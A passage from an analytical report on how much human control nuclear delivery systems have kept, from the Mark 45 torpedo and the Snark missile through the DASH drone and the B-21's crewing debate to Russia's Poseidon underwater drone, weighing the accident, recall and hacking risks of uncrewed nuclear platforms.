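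The submarine USS Scorpion had two Mark 45s with nuclear warheads aboard in May 1968, the month it was lost, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. In December 1967, one of its conventional Mark 37 torpedoes had started up by accident inside a tube, and the crew had to expel it before it could detonate. If a Mark 45 had started up the same way, its warhead still could not have exploded without the signal along its wire.

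Jolie says the Mark 45 entered service in about 1958, while the Naval Submarine League puts the first production deliveries in the 1963 fiscal year. Both say that it left service in 1976. By then the conventional Mark 48 had shown that it could do the job, and the navy had begun to doubt whether using tactical nuclear weapons against submarines was wise. Neither account mentions a failure of control as a reason for the withdrawal. In 1986 defence experts argued that American submarines might again need nuclear torpedoes, this time against improved Soviet boats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear-Armed Torpedoes Urged for U.S. Submarines*.

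### A missile that crossed oceans

Wire guidance would not work for a weapon that had to reach another continent. The Northrop Snark, America's first long-range cruise missile, was an uncrewed jet weighing 48,000 pounds, or about 22 tonnes. *The Day They Lost the Snark* (Anderson, 2004) says the air force originally gave it a bomber's designation, B-62. Two rocket boosters lifted it off a mobile launcher before the jet engine took over. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop SM-62 Snark* gives its range as 6,325 miles and its speed as 650 miles per hour, so a full-range flight would have taken nearly ten hours.

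Inertial instruments build up errors over a flight that long. The Snark corrected them with a star tracker, comparing the stars it observed with stored position data and adjusting its flight path to match. According to the Air Force Space and Missile Museum, no missile had done this before. Near the target, the nose separated from the rest of the missile, and the warhead inside it fell the remaining distance like an artillery shell.

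People chose each Snark's target before launch. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, writes that Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, planned to use Snarks mainly against enemy defences, especially radars, so that crewed bombers could get through. Snarks flew at about the same speed as the bombers, so they would have had to leave no later than the aircraft whose route they were clearing. The National Museum's description of the guidance covers a Doppler radar, the star tracker and the final fall, but mentions no radio link for changing the target or recalling the missile. If operational Snarks had no such link and the crisis had ended during the flight, the air force could have recalled the bombers, but the Snarks would have gone on to their targets.

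The missiles might also have missed their targets. CSIS's *SM-62 Snark* gives an initial circular error probable of 31.5 kilometres, meaning that half the missiles would land within that distance of the target. Adding the star tracker reduced the figure to about 8 kilometres. We Are The Mighty's *That time an American cruise missile hit the wrong continent* says that no Snark ever came closer than about eight miles, or 13 kilometres. Both can't be right, because by the CSIS figure half the missiles should have landed within 8 kilometres. The popular article may have garbled a statistic, but a conventional warhead would be useless even with an error of 8 kilometres. The Snark's warhead had a yield of 3 to 4 megatons, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank, so it could destroy a radar site from some kilometres away.

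The Snark also had reliability problems. CSIS reports that its guidance systems often malfunctioned or lost power in flight. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force counts 97 test launches at Cape Canaveral through 1960, and several mishaps led people to call the sea off Florida "Snark infested waters". However, the AFMC history office says that although the first two N-25s, an early version, crashed, the type's overall flight record was very good. Anderson notes that in October 1957 a Snark flew from Florida to Ascension Island in the South Atlantic.

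### The Snark that flew to Brazil

On 5 December 1956 the air force launched the 62nd Snark test flight from Florida. The missile was supposed to fly towards Puerto Rico and return to its base, but it stopped responding to signals. Controllers sent the self-destruct command, which had no effect, and fighters sent to shoot the missile down could not intercept it. It flew out of tracking range, last seen heading towards Brazil, according to We Are The Mighty. CSIS reports that a farmer found it in the Brazilian rainforest in 1983.

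The test missile presumably carried no live warhead, and nothing suggests that the crash hurt anyone. But the air force had prepared for a loss of control on this flight, with a radio link, a destruct command and fighters within reach, and none of them stopped the missile. In a war, a Snark would have been far from American fighters and radars for most of its flight. If its star tracker had failed halfway, nobody would have known where the warhead would fall.

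The air force continued the programme after the incident and put its first Snark on alert on 18 March 1960 at Presque Isle in Maine. Brookings writes that a squadron of 30 missiles was in place in February 1961 and that President Kennedy ordered them withdrawn the next month as "obsolete and of marginal utility". The air force disbanded the wing that June. By then it had ballistic missiles that were much faster and harder to stop. Brookings puts the programme's cost at $4.2 billion in 1996 dollars, without the warheads. Northrop had promised to develop the missile within two and a half years, at an average of $80,000 each.

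The Snark's withdrawal did not give people more control after launch, because ballistic missiles can't be called back either. But a ballistic missile reaches another continent in about half an hour, so there is much less time for the reason for an attack to disappear before the missile lands.

### A drone helicopter for old destroyers

The QH-50 DASH (Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopter) could return to the ship that launched it. The navy wanted it for Second World War destroyers that it was refitting to hunt Soviet submarines. The destroyers' improved sonar could detect distant submarines, but the ships had no room for a full-size helicopter to attack them. Rockets were an alternative, but Naval Gazing (2026) explains that the ones the navy developed were unguided, so they might drop a torpedo too far from the submarine, and that the launcher for the later model, ASROC, was large and expensive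 to fit to old ships.

The DASH helicopter had no sensors of its own. According to an account from its manufacturer, Gyrodyne, two people controlled it from the ship. An officer on deck flew the take-off, then handed over to a controller in the combat information centre, where the crew combined radar and sonar data. The controller watched the helicopter's position on radar and the submarine's position on sonar, and steered the helicopter until the two positions matched. Once the crew had identified the contact as an enemy submarine, the controller threw one switch to arm the weapon and another to release it.

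The ship's crew therefore chose the target and decided when to attack, and they could call the helicopter back at any time before the drop. After the drop, they could not control the weapon. A conventional Mark 44 torpedo would search for the submarine by sound, while a depth charge would only sink. With a nuclear depth charge, releasing the weapon would have been the last human decision, whereas a submarine crew that fired a Mark 45 could still decide not to detonate it when it reached its target.

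The navy clearly planned a nuclear version of the DASH. Smithsonian Magazine writes that the navy needed an aircraft that could carry either a Mark 57 nuclear depth bomb or two torpedoes. Vice says the DASH could carry the same bomb, which it calls the B57. Gyrodyne and the technical history *Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH* instead name the Mark 17 depth charge with a W44 warhead, which the history describes as an option for the final model, the QH-50D.

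None of these accounts says that the navy certified the helicopter to carry a nuclear weapon, or names a ship that kept one aboard for it. They also disagree about the type of bomb, which is another reason for caution, although the navy may have considered both. The public evidence indicates that the navy had a requirement for a nuclear DASH and probably made some provision for carrying the weapon, but it does not show that the navy deployed one. Horowitz and colleagues describe crewed launch platforms as the historical norm, and an operational nuclear DASH would have been an exception.

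A nuclear weapon carried by DASH on a real attack would have depended on a helicopter that the navy was losing in large numbers. Gyrodyne built 373 of the QH-50C and 370 of the QH-50D. By some estimates that Vice cites, the navy lost more than 400 in the programme's eight years, from November 1962 to January 1971. That is more than half of those 743 aircraft, or about one a week. The estimates don't include the number of flights, so the chance of losing a helicopter on any one mission can't be calculated from them. Crews would have had no reason to load a nuclear weapon for training, so most of these losses would not have involved one.

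Vice quotes Norman Polmar and Robert S. Norris, historians of the American nuclear arsenal, who write that destroyers sailing with aircraft carriers also kept their drones on deck during the voyage out to conserve them. Drone losses are probably a large part of why the navy gave up the DASH so soon, though the programme's cost and other demands on the budget may also have contributed.

### When the link failed

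The wire kept a person in charge of the Mark 45's warhead because the warhead could not explode without a signal sent through the wire. A link that only lets people intervene gives them much weaker control. The Snark tested in 1956 had a link of this kind, and the missile kept flying when the link failed. An operational Snark would have needed no signal after launch to reach its target and drop its warhead.

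These weapons raised the same conflict between "always" and "never" that a nuclear drone bomber would. The navy wanted to be sure that the Mark 45's warhead would not explode without an order, so it accepted that an enemy submarine would survive if the torpedo's wire broke. The air force accepted that nobody could stop the Snark because it wanted a missile that would reach its target even without communications.

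Distance explains much of the difference. The Mark 45 travelled at most about 14 kilometres, and the submarine's sonar could follow the target throughout. The DASH had a range of roughly 35 miles, and the ship's crew could see both the helicopter and the target submarine on their instruments. A Snark would have been thousands of miles from its controllers. Even with a reliable radio, they would have known little about what was happening at the target. They could have cancelled the attack because the political situation had changed, but not because the missile was about to hit the wrong place.

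The nuclear payload may also help explain the Mark 45's lack of autonomy. The navy already had acoustic homing on the Mark 37, so designers could have tried to let the nuclear torpedo find its own target. They may have left homing out partly because such a powerful warhead didn't need it. Unlike the Mark 45, the conventional Mark 48 that replaced it can continue an attack after losing its link to the operators. They can also steer it by wire, but if the wire breaks, the torpedo switches to fully autonomous homing, according to Lockheed Martin's *5 Fast Facts About the MK 48 Heavyweight Torpedo* (2025).

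## The B-21 bomber and the reasons nuclear weapons stay on crewed aircraft

The B-21 Raider is a stealth bomber that Northrop Grumman is building for the U.S. Air Force to carry both conventional and nuclear weapons. The air force plans to start fielding it in 2027. Its fact sheet, *B-21 Raider*, describes the bomber as "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations". A B-21 that took off with a nuclear weapon and no crew would be an uncrewed nuclear platform, which no country is publicly known to have fielded. It would also be a bigger step than the DASH helicopter, which stayed within about 35 miles of the ship that controlled it. But the air force plans to put two pilots in the B-21, and several of its generals have said they want people aboard for the nuclear mission.

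### From "optionally manned" to two pilots

When the air force began planning a new bomber, it had not decided whether the aircraft would have a crew or a nuclear role. In May 2009 General Norton Schwartz, then its chief of staff, wanted a Pentagon review to settle both questions, according to Government Executive's *Air Force chief is wary of pilotless bomber* (2009). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his view that remotely piloted aircraft could not survive in contested airspace and that crewed ones would remain essential for decades. The magazine also covered an event in Washington where Lieutenant General Dave Deptula said of a nuclear-armed bomber with no crew, "We could do it, [but] why would you?"

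The defense secretary nevertheless ordered a bomber "capable of manned and unmanned operations". The War Zone's *Document Confirms B-21 To Be Delivered Optionally Manned And Nuclear Capable* quotes this order from a heavily redacted 2015 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general. According to the audit, the basic aircraft must have everything it needs to carry and release the B61-12 nuclear bomb, and Congress required it to be certified for nuclear use two years after it first became operational. The published passages treat the uncrewed option and the nuclear role as separate requirements, and none requires the bomber to fly nuclear missions without a crew.

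The Pentagon had capped the price at $550 million per aircraft, and in May 2012 the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers, said an uncrewed version would probably be hard to afford at first. Nextgov's *General* (2012) called this surprising. Horowitz and colleagues also quote a 2013 air force report on remotely piloted aircraft, which said that using them for nuclear strikes "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed". The report added that the air force might not consider it even with safeguards.

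In September 2016 General Robin Rand, who by then led the same command, said that the air force was planning on a crewed B-21. "I like the man in the loop", he said, particularly for the nuclear mission (*Air Force Wants to Keep Man in the Loop with B-21 Raider*, 2016). Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, took him to mean that the aircraft would always have a crew when it carried nuclear weapons. But Rand was stating a preference, and they point out that it isn't official policy. He also used "in the loop" more narrowly than most people do. He evidently wanted someone in the cockpit, whereas the term usually also covers a pilot on the ground who has to approve every attack.

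More recently the air force has debated how many of the crew should be pilots. General Thomas Bussiere, a later head of the command, recommended one pilot and one weapon systems officer. The War Zone's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities* took this as a sign of how much the aircraft could do by itself. Asked in January 2026 whether the bomber would still be optionally manned, Bussiere's successor, General Stephen Davis, called that "a future capability" and said the air force was planning for crewed use, according to The War Zone's *B-21 Raider Future Insights From Global Strike Command’s Top General*.

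On 9 July 2026 the U.S. Air Force decided on two pilots for the B-21. Its announcement, *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*, says only that this arrangement best supports the aircraft's mission and that some weapon systems officers will retrain as pilots. The air force released no further criteria (Stars and Stripes, 2026), so the decision is weak evidence about its views on nuclear weapons. Davis had said that the older B-2 got two pilots partly because it was expensive and few were being built. *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* (Trevithick, 2026) adds that the air force might still consider flying with a single pilot later.

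### What a nuclear-armed drone would offer

In *Unmanned and nuclear* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009), Adam Lowther, a researcher at an air force institute, argued for replacing the nuclear bombers with a stealth drone based on the X-47B, a navy demonstrator. The drone would carry two B61 bombs and cost about $150 million, compared with more than $1 billion for the crewed bomber then planned. Because it would be small, it could use shorter runways, so the air force could spread the fleet over more bases in a crisis. It could also wait for a mobile target to reappear and fly through radioactive areas that might kill a pilot.

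The cost advantage now looks smaller than Lowther expected. The air force puts the average price of a B-21 at $692 million in 2022 dollars, and his $150 million figure was an estimate for an aircraft that nobody had developed. The air force would also have to pay to finish and test an uncrewed mode before the B-21 could use it.

Endurance is a better argument. Horowitz and colleagues write that drones refuelled in the air could stay up for several days, until they ran short of engine lubricant or something broke. They also mention a 64-day record for a refuelled aircraft, which two men set in a Cessna 172 in 1958. Military crews can also rest in flight. The B-2 has a small cot, and Davis expects the B-21 to have room to sleep, a toilet and somewhere to prepare food. Two pilots can probably manage any single bombing mission, but they would struggle to keep the same aircraft on patrol for a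 week.

A drone also puts no crew at risk. This matters more on peacetime patrols, where accidents have killed bomber crews, than in an all-out nuclear war, which would kill millions of people anyway.

### Lost drones

In 2011 American operators lost contact with an RQ-170, a secret stealth reconnaissance drone, over Afghanistan, and it ended up in Iran. Iranian television showed it largely intact. Iran claimed to have taken it over electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Depp and Scharre also describe a small army drone that flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver in 2017 after its operators lost contact.

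If the RQ-170 had carried a nuclear bomb, Iran would have obtained the design of a warhead and the material to build one. The United States might have bombed the wreck or sent troops to recover it, and either could have started a war.

Better autonomy would help most when a drone loses only its radio link. A drone that can navigate without satellites and land by itself can return to base, and many drones are already programmed to return when they lose contact. Software can do much less about an engine failure or a missile hit. Pilots can't always save an aircraft in those cases either, but they can try to steer it away from a town or a border, and survivors can help searchers find the bombs.

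### Twelve drones in the air all year

Accident rates give a rough idea of the risk. The U.S. Air Force publishes the number of serious accidents, or Class A mishaps, per 100,000 flight hours for each type of aircraft. A Class A mishap kills or permanently disables someone, or causes damage above a threshold of a few million dollars. If an air force kept twelve nuclear-armed drones in the air all year, they would fly 12 × 8,760 = 105,120 hours, so the published rate is about the number of serious accidents to expect each year.

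The Predator and the Reaper, the air force's best-known armed drones, have had lifetime accident rates in the single digits per 100,000 hours, though the Predator's rate was considerably higher in its early years. The table assumes a middle value of three. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of a year without any is e⁻ⁿ, where n is the expected number of accidents that year.

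| Serious accidents per 100,000 hours (assumed) | Expected accidents a year | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 35% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 4% |
| 10 | 10.5 | under 0.01% |

At the middle value, the air force would expect about three serious accidents a year involving an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. Even if the drones were thirty times safer, it would still expect one roughly every ten years.

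The estimate is crude. Reapers are fairly cheap aircraft with one engine, and a nuclear bomber would have more backup systems and stricter maintenance. Drones on long patrols would also take off and land less often per hour flown, and many accidents happen during takeoff and landing. But they would need to refuel in the air, which Reapers don't normally do, and the calculation leaves out enemy fire and training flights. The number of lost or damaged warheads would be lower than the number of accidents, because a Class A mishap doesn't always destroy the aircraft and a crash doesn't always break open a bomb.

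### Palomares and Thule

The United States once flew patrols like these with crews. In the 1960s Strategic Air Command kept up to about a dozen nuclear-armed B-52s in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy all its bombers on the ground.

On 17 January 1966 a US B-52 bomber collided with its tanker aircraft while refuelling above the Spanish village of Palomares. Seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft died. The bomber was carrying four hydrogen bombs, three of which fell on land. The conventional explosives in two of these went off on impact and scattered plutonium over the fields. The fourth bomb sank in the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took about eighty days to find and recover it.

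On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in the cabin of another B-52 near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. Six of the seven crew members bailed out and survived. The aircraft crashed on the sea ice, where the explosives in its four bombs detonated and spread plutonium. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command ended the patrols soon afterwards.

Strategic Air Command lost five B-52s with nuclear weapons aboard between January 1961 and January 1968, though not all of them were on patrol at the time. Twelve bombers flying continuously for those seven years would have logged about 736,000 hours, which gives 0.7 losses per 100,000 hours. The command flew fewer patrols towards the end, so the true rate was probably higher. The figure cannot be compared directly with a Class A rate because it counts only destroyed aircraft, but it suggests that crewed patrols were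 dangerous too.

The crews could not prevent either accident. Having a crew even contributed to the one at Thule, because the fire started when hot air from the cabin heating ignited foam cushions, and a drone has no cabin to heat. If better automation brought the accident rate of drones below that of crewed bombers, these accidents would no longer be an argument for having a crew, but for ending all airborne nuclear patrols.

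### Jamming, recall and hacking

A remote pilot needs a radio link to fly a drone, and a government needs one to order an attack or call it off. Better autonomy can remove the need for the pilot's link, but the government's decision to go to war must still reach the drone by radio, so the drone remains vulnerable to jamming.

Under a Cold War procedure called positive control, crewed bombers flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue. Engineers could program a drone to do the same, and it would probably follow the rule more strictly than a crew would. Pilots are more useful than a drone when something happens that the rule doesn't cover. For example, if the radio fails completely, they can follow hand signals from a pilot flying alongside.

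Lowther lists recall among the advantages of a drone, because nobody can call back an intercontinental missile. A crewed bomber can also be recalled, and it has more ways than a drone to receive the order. Drones would therefore make nuclear forces easier to recall if they replaced missiles, but probably harder to recall if they replaced bombers.

Hacking is a different problem, because more autonomy may make it worse. Horowitz and colleagues point out that an intruder could get in through the radio link or through maintenance software on the ground. A drone with more software has more places where errors or malicious code could go unnoticed, and it has no crew to shut down the affected system.

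They also consider the possibility that a third party takes over one country's nuclear-armed drone and uses it against another, although they think this less likely. To detonate a modern American nuclear bomb, the intruder would also need the code that unlocks it. Without the code, the intruder could still crash the drone or fly it towards a country whose radar operators could not tell that the bomb was locked.

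### What the surety rules assume

American nuclear surety rules rely on people being close by. The two-person rule, for example, requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, each able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. It isn't obvious how to apply this to a drone in flight. The rule is meant to ensure that somebody trustworthy is watching, and a drone on patrol has only the people at the other end of its link, even if one could argue that it complies because nobody has access to its weapon.

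Depp and Scharre go further and argue that surety requires direct, physical human control over a nuclear weapon until someone decides to carry out a strike. Taken literally, this would rule out some present practice, such as keeping Minuteman missiles in unstaffed silos miles from the underground control centres where the launch officers sit. That arrangement is acceptable because the silos don't move, guards can drive to them, and buried cables connect them to the crews. A drone bomber would have none of these protections, so their argument holds for aircraft even if the general principle is too strong.

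Having people present doesn't guarantee surety either. Lowther mentions an incident in August 2007 in which an air force crew flew six cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing that they carried real nuclear warheads. Software that checked what the aircraft was carrying might have caught the error. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* likewise argues that AI could strengthen human control in some settings, and notes that controlling access to the weapons is a high priority for nuclear states.

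Better technology could therefore do some of what the rules are meant to do, such as detect tampering or an unauthorised attempt to arm a bomb. The government would still have to rewrite any rules that require people to be present, and it could do so whenever it decided the benefit was large enough.

### What a drone would add to missiles and submarines

A nuclear-armed drone would be of little benefit to the United States, which already has missiles in silos and on submarines. Enough of those submarines are at sea at any time to retaliate after a surprise attack. A drone is clearly better than a crewed bomber at staying in the air for days with nuclear weapons aboard, but the United States gave up that mission in 1968, and since 1991 it hasn't kept bombers armed and ready on the ground either. This is a good answer to Deptula's question, regardless of how well the drone flies.

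Better autonomy would make a nuclear drone cheaper and safer, but it wouldn't create a need for one. A country might need one if its submarines became easy to find. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives this as an example of how AI could raise nuclear risk, since an enemy who combined AI with better sensors might locate the submarines. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon. Cheap underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, they can't send much data through water, and an attacker would have to find every submarine at almost the same time. But they add that governments may act because they fear such technology, even if it doesn't work.

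The B-21 could also make a nuclear drone cheaper to develop. In 2009 the United States would have had to develop one from the beginning. If the air force completes the B-21's uncrewed mode for conventional missions, it will own aircraft that can fly without a crew and are already equipped for nuclear bombs. The remaining cost would be small, and the decision whether to use them as nuclear drones would depend mostly on the other objections.

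### Signalling with an empty cockpit

Governments sometimes send bombers towards a rival in a crisis to show that they are serious. Both Lowther and Horowitz et al. think drones could be useful for this, because drones could stay near the rival longer or operate from more places.

But a rival may be more willing to shoot down an aircraft with nobody in it. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. A government that sends a crew risks their lives and would find it harder to ignore an attack on them, so the signal is more credible. A nuclear weapon on the drone would also raise the stakes, but only if the rival knew it was there.

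Autonomy has little bearing on this, because even a drone that flies perfectly has no crew whose death would force its government to respond. A government could announce that it would treat an attack on the drone like an attack on a crewed bomber, but a rival might not believe it.

### The views of the people in charge

Lowther acknowledges that many airmen believe a person aboard brings accountability and moral certainty to the nuclear mission. Although pilots run the air force, it has operated nuclear missiles without them for more than sixty years, so its officers don't object to automation as such. Accepting missiles but not nuclear-armed drones is fairly consistent, because a missile leaves only after leaders have ordered an attack, while a drone could take off before then.

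Trust also doesn't follow directly from performance. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people preferred human forecasters to an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better, and lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in humans after a mistake. In a survey by Schneider and MacDonald, soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones and thought pilots in the air had more "skin in the game". There was no evidence that those pilots performed better, and other military personnel have disputed the survey's result.

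If nuclear officers react the same way, they would accept a drone only if it were much safer than a crewed bomber, and one bad crash could undo years of progress. But this restraint depends on who holds the senior posts. Bussiere recommended a crew with only one pilot, while Davis described the matter as undecided before the air force settled on two. Depp and Scharre therefore want the Pentagon to make the generals' preference official policy.

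### Leaders who distrust their officers

Other governments may weigh these reasons differently. In 2012 a Russian air force general said that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Russia lost bombers to Ukrainian drones in June 2025 and may now fear for its second-strike forces. A state with that fear has more to gain from aircraft that can stay away from their bases for days.

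Horowitz and colleagues also describe a domestic motive for automation. A leader who fears a coup might automate his nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can control them. Crewed bombers require him to hand nuclear weapons to pilots who could defect, refuse an order or join the plotters. If he used drones instead, he would depend only on the people who program them, maintain them and hold the codes. One disloyal programmer could do more damage than one disloyal pilot, but he would have fewer people to trust and could keep them all in one guarded building.

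Better autonomy strengthens this argument because it reduces the number of people the leader has to trust. The accident risk would remain, but a leader who expects his own air force to overthrow him may consider a crash every few years the smaller danger. He would also lose the safeguard of a bomber crew that can refuse to carry out an attack he orders in a panic, though he might not value it.

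## Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone

Poseidon is an uncrewed underwater vehicle that Russia is developing to carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy coast. It is about as long as a railway carriage and runs on a small nuclear reactor that should let it cross an ocean. It is the best-known possible exception to the rule that autonomous weapons do not carry nuclear warheads. But as of early December 2026, no public evidence confirms that Russia has a finished Poseidon it could use in a war. Russia says it has tested the vehicle. It has one submarine that can carry Poseidon and another on sea trials.

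### From the T-15 to the 2025 test

The Soviet Union started two nuclear torpedo programmes in the 1950s, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). One produced the T-5, a torpedo of ordinary size for use against ships. The other was for the T-15, a torpedo about 23 metres long that was meant to carry a thermonuclear warhead into an American naval base. Its batteries limited its range to roughly 30 kilometres, so its submarine would have had to come very close to a defended coast. Soviet naval officers objected, and the government dropped the project in the mid-1950s.

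In the early 1960s Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, proposed a torpedo with a very large warhead and a nuclear reactor that would remove the limit on its range. By his own account, cited in Lemmer's *Poseidon* (2022), the navy's leaders rejected the idea. Sakharov wrote that the thought of such a slaughter disgusted one admiral, and that he himself felt ashamed.

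Accounts differ on when the present project began. The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026) dates it to the 1980s. An article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, published in translation by ifeng as *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), puts the first studies around 1990 and the first prototype trials in the mid-2000s.

The best early evidence that Poseidon was more than a bluff is the Sarov, a test submarine launched in 2007. The submarine analyst H. I. Sutton points out in Covert Shores' *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified* that it has a forward-facing hangar about 24 metres long. Russia paid for the Sarov when it could hardly afford new combat submarines, although it could have bluffed much more cheaply.

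The public first learned of Poseidon in November 2015, when the Russian channel NTV broadcast a page about the weapon, then called "Status-6". The page described a weapon for destroying important economic sites on an enemy's coast and contaminating large areas so badly that they would be unusable for a long time. The Kremlin called the broadcast a mistake, though Lemmer writes that it looked orchestrated. Putin officially announced the weapon and four other new delivery systems in a speech on 1 March 2018.

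On 29 October 2025 Putin said that Russia had tested Poseidon the day before. According to the Kremlin transcript in Navy Leaders' *Russia claims nuclear underwater drone test success*, he said that a submarine had launched it with a booster motor and that its reactor had then powered it for the first time, for "a certain period of time". American intelligence had already counted at least 11 trials by the time of Lemmer's brief. If Putin's account is right, none of those trials combined a submarine launch with a run on reactor power. He did not say how far or how fast the vehicle went, and no independent measurement appears to be public.

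The announcement also had a political purpose. The War Zone's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025) describes it as part of a pattern of nuclear signalling. The Moscow Times' *Putin Defies Trump With Second Nuclear Weapons Test in Days* (2025) reports that Russia had announced a test of a nuclear-powered cruise missile three days earlier, and that President Trump had said that test was not "appropriate".

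### Belgorod and Khabarovsk

Poseidon does not fit into ordinary torpedo tubes, so the navy needs special submarines to carry it. Only one, the Belgorod, can launch it today, according to Il Giornale's *Khabarovsk, il sottomarino russo che può lanciare i Poseidon*. The Belgorod, rebuilt from an unfinished cruise-missile submarine, also has other jobs, such as spying and carrying a smaller deep-diving submarine.

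The Khabarovsk is the first submarine designed from the start to carry Poseidon. Satellite images suggest that this is its main purpose, according to El Español's *Así avanza el submarino Khabarovsk, diseñado para los torpedos nucleares Poseidón* (2026). Work on it started in 2014, and it was due to enter service in 2020, but the shipyard launched it only on 1 November 2025. It first put to sea on 17 August 2026. Nilsen's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (2026) relies on Russian military blogs for this date, because neither the shipyard nor state media had announced the voyage. The submarine must still complete its trials and be accepted by the navy (El Cronista, *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine*, 2026).

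The size of the planned force is uncertain. The Russian state agency TASS has reported plans for 30 or 32 Poseidons on four submarines. The Khabarovsk reportedly holds six. The Belgorod holds six according to Lemmer, but four according to The Insider. Nilsen writes that construction of the Orenburg, the second submarine of the Khabarovsk's class, began in 2025, and that it isn't known whether work on the third has started.

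Russian officials describe Poseidon as unfinished. In July 2026 Putin said Russia was working to complete it and put it on combat duty, according to Sputnik's *俄社会组织：“波塞冬”潜航器载具“哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇即将列装海军部队* (2026). Experts who spoke to Izvestia that October said trials were continuing, probably from the Belgorod, and that the first Poseidons would go on duty before 2030. American intelligence had earlier expected them in 2027.

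The Insider finds no confirmation that Poseidon exists as a finished, deployable weapon. It adds that Russia can test the components but not the complete system, because a full test would risk an environmental catastrophe. The Belgorod may well have carried prototypes. Russia could conceivably arm one in an emergency, but commanders would have little reason to trust such an improvised weapon.

### Claimed and estimated performance

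Almost every published figure comes from Russian officials, Russian media or outsiders who reason from them.

| | Claims and press reports | Outside estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Izvestia, in ifeng: about 20 m long, 2 m across | Lemmer: about 25 m long, 1.5 to 2 m across |
| Top speed | El Cronista: up to 100 knots; Izvestia: 60 to 70 knots | Covert Shores: 70 knots plausible, 100 too fast |
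| Depth | El Cronista: about 1,000 m | Lemmer: up to 1,000 m |
| Range | El Cronista: up to 10,000 km | Lemmer: practically unlimited |
| Yield | Russian media in 2015: 100 megatons; TASS in 2018: 2 megatons | Most experts, according to Lemmer: 2 megatons |

Nobody outside Russia has published measurements of Poseidon's depth or range, so outside estimates are hardly independent of Russian claims. A reactor can run for a very long time, so a broken pump or a navigation error is more likely to limit the drone's range in practice than a lack of fuel.

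Estimates of Poseidon's speed can be checked against the power it would need, which grows roughly with the cube of speed. Reaching 100 knots would take nearly three times as much power as 70, from a reactor that has to fit inside a tube two metres wide. Putin says the reactor is a hundred times smaller than a submarine's. Even 70 knots (130 kilometres an hour) would be well above the speeds Lemmer gives for conventional torpedoes (about 50 knots) and American attack submarines (25).

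Putin also claims that nobody can intercept Poseidon. Sutton partly agrees, because present-day torpedoes would struggle to reach something so deep and fast. But a vehicle moving at 70 knots makes a lot of noise, and Sutton disputes Putin's claim that Poseidon is quiet, as Horowitz and colleagues note. It probably couldn't be both fast and hard to hear. It would also lose the protection of depth near its target. The sea off New York is less than 200 metres deep for more than 100 kilometres from the coast, so Poseidon would spend most of an hour in shallow water even at full speed.

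Outsiders disagree most about the warhead. A figure of 100 megatons spread in 2015 along with a story about a cobalt bomb, which would produce extra radioactive fallout. Sutton calls this speculation, and Lemmer could not find the source of the number. Even a two-megaton warhead would have about 130 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and a higher yield than any warhead in the present American arsenal.

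Putin said that Poseidon's power "significantly exceeds" that of Russia's Sarmat missile (United24 Media, 2025), which doesn't quite fit the lower estimate of Poseidon's yield. Analysts usually credit the Sarmat with ten or more warheads of several hundred kilotons each, totaling more than two megatons. Either Poseidon's warhead is larger than most experts think, or Putin exaggerated.

### The radioactive tsunami

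Russian television has often presented Poseidon as a weapon that could flood a country. The Insider quotes the presenter Dmitry Kiselyov, who claimed that an explosion off the British coast could cause a tsunami that would destroy the island. One of Izvestia's experts made a similar claim in October 2026.

An underwater explosion turns only a little of its energy into waves. A 1996 report for the U.S. Defense Nuclear Agency, which Lemmer cites, put the share at about 5% in shallow water. For a two-megaton warhead, that is 0.1 megatons. The waves of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami are estimated to have carried about one to five megatons, or 10 to 50 times as much.

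A 100-megaton warhead would put about five megatons into waves, so energy alone would not rule out the tsunami claim for a warhead that big. But an explosion makes shorter waves than an earthquake does, and they spread in a ring from one point and tend to break on the shallow shelf before they reach land. An earthquake lifts the sea along hundreds of kilometres of fault, which makes very long waves that keep most of their energy until they reach the shore. According to The Insider, calculations and modelling show that an underwater nuclear explosion can't produce a catastrophic radioactive tsunami.

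The threat of radioactive contamination is more credible than that of a tsunami. In 1946 the United States exploded a 23-kiloton bomb under water at Bikini Atoll. The radioactive spray contaminated the target ships so badly that the navy could not clean most of them and eventually sank them. A much larger explosion in the harbour of a port city would destroy the port and could leave the surrounding area uninhabitable for years, even without a tsunami. An explosion in the air above the city would probably destroy more of it, as Lemmer points out, but would produce less fallout.

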